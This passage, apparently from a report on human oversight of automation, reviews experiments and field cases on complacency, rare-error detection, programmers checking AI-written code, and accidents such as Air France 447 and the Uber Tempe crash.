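The table pools results from 18 experiments, most of them with students, on how performance changes with the degree of automation. Each experiment compared at least two systems, one of which did more of the work or took over a later stage of it, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. The figures are average rank correlations between the degree of automation and each outcome. A correlation of 1 means that the outcome always rises with more automation, and −1 means that it always falls.

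| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |

People with more automation thus tend to perform better while it works and worse when it fails. The workload result is the least certain, because two experiments found that people felt considerably busier with more automation. Performance after a failure dropped most steeply in a handful of experiments that compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also select the action, where the correlation reached −0.90. Coding agents both select actions and carry them out.

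These averages are rough because the pooling ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant and ignored how large the differences were. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such a ranking can support conclusions about the effects of automation at all. The failures in the second row are complete breakdowns, in which people knew they had to take over. In software, those results apply more to an engineer who must repair a payment system she did not write than to her chance of noticing a silent defect.

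### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the targets they search for when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

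People miss very rare targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players, who had 78 kinds of illegal item to look for, found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

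Part of the explanation is that people adapt to what they usually find. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes how people searching for rare targets demand stronger evidence before they report one and give up sooner when they haven't found one. But rarity can also have the opposite effect, called "concept change," in which people widen their idea of a target as clear examples become scarce. A reviewer whose agent no longer makes serious mistakes might start rejecting changes over matters of taste.

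Under the low-prevalence effect, reviewers should catch a smaller share of AI errors as those errors become rarer, but more errors won't necessarily ship. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of defects when half of all changes are defective, and 40% when only 1% are. In every 1,000 changes, she misses 50 defects in the first case and four in the second. Her oversight has eroded, because she catches 60% of defects instead of 90%, but far fewer defects reach customers.

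The effect also weakens the economic case for checking, because people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. In the same example, the error rate falls by a factor of 50, but the share of checks that find a defect falls by a factor of 75, from 45% to 0.6%.

The most worrying detail for engineering is that people seem to respond to the frequency of each kind of target separately, so finding common targets does not keep them alert for rare ones. Correcting an agent's naming and formatting every day may not make an engineer any more likely to notice a rule that deletes legitimate purchases.

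The effect is probably a different size in code review. In most of these experiments, people spent seconds on each image and knew exactly what a target looked like. A code reviewer has more time but often has to work out what counts as a defect before looking for one.

### Better AI and less careful recruiters

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, accepted its recommendation more often, and made less accurate assessments than recruiters with the weaker AI. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference in accuracy.

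This is a stronger result than a falling catch rate, because the loss of the recruiters' effort outweighed the improvement in the AI. The same can happen in the model by Athey, Bryan and Gans when an AI is good but not nearly perfect. In the baggage example, by contrast, the gain from rarer errors easily outweighed the extra misses. The recruiter study was a single experiment on one kind of judgment, however, and the recruiters did not have to work with anyone they chose.

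People can also rely too little on AI, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found with overconfident fact-checkers. Whether people over-rely or under-rely seems to depend on the task and on how capable they think they are.

### When looking less often is sensible

Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several instruments to watch should look less often at a reliable one, and even the best schedule for checking them will miss some failures. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge that entered the danger zone returned to a safe value after ten seconds if nobody responded. A participant who glanced at it every 20 seconds would miss half of these events. To call that participant complacent, a researcher has to show that the participant should have looked more often.

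This objection still partly applies to the 1993 flight simulation. A participant who has seen the automation's reliability drop has good reason to watch it more closely, so the group with varying reliability may have had better information about the risk. The difference between the groups could come from sensible choices about how often to check the automation, from complacency, or from both.

The results of Skitka's first experiment are harder to explain as a sensible use of limited attention. If the aided students had looked at the gauges less to concentrate on the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the unaided students, but they did not. They also reported just as much effort. They underestimated the aid, believing it gave notice of about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They appear to have become less vigilant without gaining anything elsewhere. However,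 they were participating for course credit, so they had little reason to care about missing an event, and Skitka did not calculate how often an ideal participant would have looked at the gauges.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people from the general population on searches in which 10% or 50% of displays contained a target. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This also bears on the objection, because mind wandering is hard to describe as a decision to sample less, although people may let their minds wander more when they expect to find nothing.

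A more direct test is to compare what people check with what they would need to check. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), in which 24 participants supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. They recorded which information each participant consulted before accepting a diagnosis. Participants verified too little to be sure that the aid was right, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have verified the least. Full verification is a demanding standard, though, because it may take more effort than it saves.

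An experiment could distinguish complacency from habituation by fixing the error rate, the cost of each check and the loss from each missed error, and telling participants all three. The researcher could then calculate the optimal amount of checking and compare it with how much participants do. If they check less than that from the start, they are complacent. If they start at the optimal level and later fall below it, habituation is the likelier cause.

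### Which countermeasures worked

In Skitka's second experiment, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, rather than that they could, did not significantly reduce commission or omission errors. Nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction, as was done for half of the participants. Explaining automation bias to students reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omissions. Skitka tested them straight after the training, so the result does not show how long the benefit lasts.

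People also seem to learn from seeing the automation fail. In an experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants who experienced failures during training later checked the aid more thoroughly, though still not completely. Bainbridge had warned against a cruder version of this idea, making the computer fail more often in real operation to keep operators alert, because they then stop trusting it. She cites a study in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

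People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Researchers have tried many ways to reduce this low-prevalence effect, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attempts. Making people wait before they answered did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Filming them improved detection overall, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones. Studies of having two people search have had mixed results. Asking people to pick the item most like a target, whether or not a target was present, did remove the effect. However, the effect returned when a 2025 experiment added a second step in which people decided whether the item they had picked was actually a target.

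Rewards have helped people find rare targets somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found them faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all rewards were equal. When rarer targets carried higher rewards, frequency had a stronger influence than reward.

The most promising method is to plant known targets. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among twelve shapes, most of them Ls. In one block, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In another, the researchers added 50 displays and told the students after each of these whether it had contained a T. For 50 of the students, the added displays were scattered through the block and all contained a T. For the other 52, the added displays came together halfway through the block, and only half contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the original 250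 displays than they did without the additions, and false alarms stayed rare.

Planted targets mainly helped students find targets of the same kind. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter grew with that letter's share of the planted targets, and there was little sign of benefit for a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking indicated that planted targets drew people's gaze to similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. In software review, planted arithmetic errors might therefore make a reviewer better at catching real arithmetic errors but no better at noticing a misunderstood request.

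Other studies are less encouraging about planted targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that when Wolfe and colleagues inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, false alarms rose along with detections. Becker's students may have avoided this increase in false alarms because a T is hard to mistake for anything else. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

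Planting defects also takes more work as real ones become rarer. The 50 displays added throughout Becker's experiment all contained a target, which raised the share of displays with one from 10% to 25%. If only 1% of an agent's changes were defective, a team would have to plant about 80 defective changes among every 250 real ones to reach 25%. Its reviewers would read almost a third more changes to improve their chances of catching two or three real defects. The experiment measured the benefit only while planted targets kept appearing, so a team could not count on it lasting after the planting stopped.

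## Experiments with programmers who check AI-written code

Researchers have also studied oversight in programming itself, by planting defects in AI-written code and counting how many of them programmers catch.

### Silent defects in an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task directly into their file. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect in two. In the other two, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment exposed the problem. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

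One task was to merge overlapping classes in a room timetable. The silent defect was a single extra character, which made the agent's code merge two classes if the second started at or before the end of the first, rather than only if it started before the end. The defect shows only when one class starts exactly as another ends. If one class runs from 9:00 to 10:00 and the next starts at 10:00, the correct code keeps them separate, but the faulty code merges them. Of the 12 people who had this defect in their code, one fixed it. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, a defect that a charge followed by an equal refund would expose.

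Across all the tasks, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The table shows how far they got in each case.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
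| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

Few participants skipped checking altogether. Most of those who missed a defect had made extra checks that could not have revealed it, and some had asked the agent to check its own code. The complacency in the flight simulations was different, because people there caught failures easily once they had nothing else to do. These programmers had no competing task and still missed most of the silent defects, so divided attention is unlikely to be the main reason. Working out what to test seems to have been the bigger problem.

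More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequently delegating work to AI agents made no detectable difference to how well people checked it.

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed one (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a full point higher on the task where they had fixed it. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make a person feel thorough. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes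 on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but part of the extra time went into repairing the code.

### After a visible failure

*Looks Fine to Me* suggests that a visible failure may make people check code more carefully, but that a single success can weaken this effect. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The paper treats this result as preliminary because the 11 cases come from only six people.

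A temporary rise in scrutiny after a failure would not fully explain these results, which is another reason for caution. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round of three tasks. Their success rate should have returned to about that level once the effect wore off, but it fell to 9%. Either the correct task made people more careless than they were at the start, or these six people were unusual. Adjusting for task difficulty did not remove the difference.

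Feedback on missed defects may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. About nine in ten made extra checks in both rounds, so the improvement came from choosing better checks and understanding the results. Practice and suspicion of the experiment could each explain some of it. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions."

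The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on the timetable to 75% on billing. The participants were also 25 years old on average and mostly intermediate programmers. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and so did not seem to need as much effort.

### Security and misplaced confidence

In an earlier experiment, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and results (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022). They gave 47 people, most of them students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 worked without it.

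People with the AI assistant wrote secure solutions less often than people without it on four of the five tasks. One task was to add a person's name and age to a database. In 36% of the solutions by people with the assistant, an attacker could have entered text that the database would run as a command, compared with 7% of the solutions by people without it. Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure on average than the others did. Among people with the assistant, those who wrote secure solutions trusted it less.

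The evidence that AI made the code less secure is weaker than these comparisons suggest. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and controlled for experience and security training, the effect was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.056).

Newer work suggests that people who don't use AI are overconfident too. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one task with GitHub's Copilot and another without it. On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. None of the solutions the researchers assessed for security was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Copilot did not make the code significantly less secure, but it helped more developers get insecure code working.

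Developers explicitly acknowledged that their solution was insecure in only three cases with Copilot and eight without it, and the difference was not significant. The standard was strict, because a single misuse made a solution count as insecure and a neutral answer did not count as an acknowledgement. Even so, only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot, although the researchers had told everyone that they would assess it.

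When Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot to review the code in 38 of these conversations for security, it corrected 13 of the 14 cases in which the code used an outdated security protocol or didn't specify one. But it corrected only 42% of the cases in which the program didn't verify that it was connected to the right server. Such a review can therefore fix flaws that the developer hasn't noticed, but can also leave serious ones in place.

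### Explanations, AI reviews and labels

Some researchers propose that people review a short statement of what the code must do instead of all the code. The statement can be written as an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a given condition is false. For example, an assertion in a ticket shop's code could require that every confirmed payment produce a ticket, which would expose a bug that loses tickets. This helps only if reviewers can tell a correct assertion from a faulty one.

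Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, had 86 Python programmers each judge ten AI-written assertions. The programmers accepted about 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. If ten in every 100 assertions were wrong and these rates held, a reviewer would reject about five wrong assertions and 23 right ones.

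Plain-language explanations did not improve the programmers' judgments overall. Incorrect or imprecise explanations led to less accurate judgments than exact ones did. They also raised average confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. Older models wrote both the assertions and the explanations. Current models probably write fewer bad ones, but a reviewer would still have to notice those that remain.

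AI-written reviews seem to help mostly with less important problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which such reviews helped expert developers find additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and did not save them time. The share of defects caught would hardly have changed if defects were weighted by harm. Developers may like the help anyway. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred starting from an AI-written review to asking the AI for help when they wanted it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

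Results on mental effort are mixed. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code increased workload for programmers at every level of experience. They still had to understand the code, but also had to manage the assistant and compare its answers with their own understanding. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people reported less mental effort when an assistant used tests to help them evaluate its code. The tests gave them concrete cases to reason about and left them fewer suggestions to judge. An aid that leaves less to check may therefore be easier to use than one that adds a conversation about the code.

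Labelling code as AI-written is a simpler measure. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent longer looking at a passage when it had the label, up to 60% longer on a complex one. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, which suggests they did not read it in finer detail. Many said they had been more thorough with the labelled code. The experiment did not measure whether reviewers found more defects in it.

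The labels also included the request that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen reviewers used it, some of them as a requirement to compare the code against. This could help a reviewer notice that an agent has misread a request, unless the request itself is ambiguous, as "stop the double charges" was.

Labeling code as AI-assisted may affect reviewers less where using AI is normal. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, and randomly varied the author's apparent seniority and use of AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, although some engineers may not have noticed it. Earlier studies had found a penalty for AI use, but in one, at a Chinese technology company, the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

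Butler and colleagues found that engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it seemed to come from a senior colleague. Reviewers might therefore rate an agent's code more highly if a senior engineer submits it. However, the researchers measured ratings rather than defects found, and the author's apparent seniority did not affect how many comments reviewers wrote. Some reviewers wrote no comments, even on code with planted bugs, so the team began to require at least one.

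### Who will be able to review later

If programming skill predicts who catches silent defects, future oversight depends partly on how people acquire that skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, with or without an AI assistant. None of them had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then, without AI, took a quiz on concepts, reading code and debugging.

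The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging, which is probably the most relevant skill for reviewing an agent's work. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think this is how that group learned more.

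Scores in the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time for the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it repeatedly to debug or verify code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
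| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, almost the same as the group without AI. This doesn't establish that asking for explanations protects learning, because participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

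Other studies also suggest that the effect depends on how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help reduced later performance without AI, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. Users who showed signs of replacing their own practice with AI tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to elite contests. That study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the slower improvement.

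Shen and Tamkin measured learning over about an hour and tested a chat assistant rather than an agent. They expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less participation. Their result is about people failing to gain skills, and it does not show that experienced engineers lose the skills they have. Still, a newcomer who delegates everything may end up reviewing payment code without having debugged any.

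### From single programmers to working teams

Comparisons within an experiment probably carry over to working teams better than the catch rates do. Skilled programmers are likely to catch more silent defects than beginners at a company too, but nothing suggests that a company's reviewers will catch 39% of them. They may catch more because they know the product and answer for its failures, or fewer because real changes are larger and defects are rarer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect. If only one change in 50 did, the low-prevalence effect would probably lower the catch rate.

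People in a laboratory also have time set aside for checking. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers with AI finished the earlier stages of their work sooner, leaving more time for verification. Eleven of the 16 who delegated the coding used the verification stage to examine the code by hand. An engineer with a queue of pull requests may instead spend the saved time on the next request.

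The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked work they had requested themselves, so the experiment did not test independent review. The experiment gave them a written list of requirements, which the engineer at the ticket shop did not have. Six tasks in one session are also too few to measure habituation over months of approving an agent's work.

Measuring catch rates inside a company would be slow. Researchers would need about 100 defective changes under each condition to distinguish a 40% catch rate from a 60% one with conventional statistical reliability. If 2% of changes are defective, that means about 5,000 changes per condition. Planting defects in real pull requests would shorten the study, but the company would need a reliable way to remove them before release.

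## The field record in aviation, driving and medicine

Software companies would need a long time to measure how many defects their reviewers catch, but other fields have supervised automation for longer and kept better records. Investigators reconstruct air crashes second by second, researchers have filmed people in partly automated cars for weeks, and cancer screening programmes can identify within two years the cancers they probably missed. This evidence comes from working pilots, drivers and doctors, though their work differs from engineering in how fast they must act and what they check.

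### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which flying skills pilots keep after years of using automation. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

The pilots could still handle the aircraft. Only two of them ever practised flying without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. But when all of them flew an arrival with neither, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses.

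The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. All 16 had once trained to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it, and only one completed the test without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Most of the pilots could still operate the equipment. Their serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

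The researchers also fed the pilots false instrument readings, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned them.

| False reading | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| Airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

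Almost every pilot noticed each failure, unlike the people in laboratory flight simulations who missed failures while busy with other tasks. But the pilots had trouble working out what the failure meant and acting on it in time. When shown false airspeed readings, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times. Those who said they practised puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better than the others, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

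The study is weaker evidence that automation caused the loss of skill, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots. They found that the more often pilots' thoughts wandered, the more navigation errors they made, and they infer that pilots may keep their mental skills if they continue to follow what the automation does. But weaker pilots may also find it harder to concentrate on the flight, which could explain the same result. If Casner and colleagues' inference is right, an engineer who follows an agent's reasoning should keep more of her skill than one who looks only at the finished pull request.

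### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the measured speeds briefly disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a different mode. The captain had already left the cockpit, so two copilots had to take over.

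France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described the crew as "completely surprised", Flying reported. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. Over the next minute, the pilots failed to understand the situation and their teamwork broke down, and each problem made the other worse, according to the BEA findings in AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. When the last values were recorded, its nose was 16 degrees above the horizon and it was falling at almost 11,000 feet per minute. The descent took less than four and a half minutes, and the crash into the Atlantic killed all 228 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

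The crew noticed the failure because the autopilot had visibly returned control to them. But they never understood that they were in a stall, the chief investigator said in DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012). The closest equivalent in software is an outage in a system built by agents, when engineers must suddenly work out what the code does. Engineers usually have more time than the pilots had, and they can often restore an earlier version.

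The cockpit displays also did not directly show the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which determines whether the wing stalls. A code reviewer can be in a similar position. If the ticket shop's agent leaves no record of why it chose ten minutes as the test for a double charge, an engineer investigating missing tickets has to infer the reason from the code.

The BEA's final report made 25 new safety recommendations, including better pilot training and cockpit design. The bureau can only recommend changes, but since 2019 the FAA has required US airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls, and European regulators have introduced similar requirements. The US rule was mainly a response to a crash near Buffalo, New York, earlier in 2009. Stall training deals with the last stage of an accident like Air France 447, but it may do less for the earlier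 stage, when a crew has to make sense of readings it has never seen together.

### Safer flights with rustier pilots

Flying became much safer during the decades when airlines automated it. Arnold Barnett, who studies air safety at MIT, estimates that passengers' risk of death worldwide fell by more than 97%, from about one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22.

Automation accounts for only part of the improvement in aviation safety, because engines, weather radar, collision warnings and crew training also improved. It has also caused accidents, including two in which software repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX because of a faulty sensor. Still, any loss of manual skill was too small to cancel the safety gains from everything else.

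Crash files make automation look worse than it is because they don't record the accidents it prevents. Suppose pilots' ordinary errors cause 90 of every 100 accidents and failed takeovers cause the other ten. If automation prevents nine-tenths of the accidents from ordinary errors but doubles those from failed takeovers, 29 accidents remain. The total has fallen by 71%, but failed takeovers now cause 20 of the 29. An investigator would see failures of oversight in most new cases, even though passengers were much safer. The files also leave out flights on which a crew noticed a fault and landed normally.

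### Drivers who get used to the system

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, and MIT's AgeLab lent volunteers cars for four weeks and filmed them driving. The best-known results concern a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. The driver must still watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel.

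IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported that drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The researchers later corrected errors in their video coding, which raised the figures to more than three times and 17 times.

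The correction seems to be mistaken in describing the 17-fold figure as a change since the start of the study. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed a later version of the same ten drivers' data. They found that late in the study, the odds of driving hands-free were about 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. The late odds with Pilot Assist were about ten times as high as in the first two weeks of using it. Both ratios are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total on the roads studied, and had both hands off the wheel for less than four minutes of it.

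Reagan and colleagues added 19 drivers in two more groups. The table shows the share of time drivers in each group spent on distracting activities such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
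| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

The results for Groups A and B fit habituation. Compared with driving manually, they were less distracted with Pilot Assist at first and more distracted after two weeks. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the beginning, and this barely changed. Group C accounts for more than four-fifths of the time with Pilot Assist, so most of the data show a high level of distraction without a clear increase.

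The groups differed in several ways, so the contrast is hard to explain. Group C had newer software, drove more on highways, and received training that stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups' training stressed its limitations. Its drivers may also have got used to the system within days, which a comparison of two-week periods would miss. The study measured distraction rather than missed hazards, and drivers may have picked easy stretches of road for eating lunch.

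Partial driving automation is a cautionary case because there was no clear safety gain to offset the distraction. IIHS noted in 2020 that adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and following distance, might make driving safer, but that field tests and insurance claims showed no similar benefit from adding lane centering.

### Reminders that drivers learn to satisfy

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. A second study, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), followed 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Autopilot measured attention by whether the driver applied force to the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then gave louder warnings, and eventually stopped the car and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

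The drivers set off 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%, as drivers learned to nudge the wheel before a reminder escalated. But they also increasingly looked away from the road, took their hands off the wheel and did other things around the time of the reminders.

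Escalation counts alone are weak evidence that the drivers had become more attentive. Counts of approval clicks in software have the same weakness. Engineers who are reminded to review carefully may learn how to dismiss the reminder.

Sharing the work with the driver may help more. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers accustomed to systems that switch off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. Drivers whose systems allowed some manual steering took a more active role. A coding agent that lets an engineer edit its work midway and then continues might likewise keep her more involved than one she can only leave alone or stop.

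### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

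The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator instead. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

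The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. Uber had removed several other safeguards before the crash:

- It had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars. Simulations by Volvo suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.
- About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The remaining operator also had to note unusual events on a tablet, and so look away from the road.
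- It filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation.

The operator had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. She had never received a reprimand and earned a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched a recording of her before the crash.

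The Uber crash is better evidence about management than about automation complacency. The NTSB called the safety driver's distraction a typical effect of complacency, but that seems too simple, since streaming a show was a deliberate breach of company rules rather than a lapse of attention. Uber made one person the last safeguard and then did not check whether she was doing the job. A software firm could do the same by cutting its required approvals from two to one to ship faster, while keeping review logs that nobody reads.

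When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator back in each car. It also installed a camera system that sends an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. In Skitka's laboratory research, pairs were not significantly better than individuals at noticing events, so a second operator may not catch many more hazards, but would probably have noticed that the driver was watching a television show.

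### Doctors who receive wrong suggestions

Radiology is a closer match for code review than driving is, because a radiologist can look at an image again, whereas driving tests attention over seconds. But time alone does not seem to protect people from automation bias. One of the main studies is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), which is discussed in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

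The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82% and 46%. Experience helped considerably, but even the experts made many errors when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers chose how often the AI was wrong, so the experiment does not show how many mistakes a real screening AI would cause.

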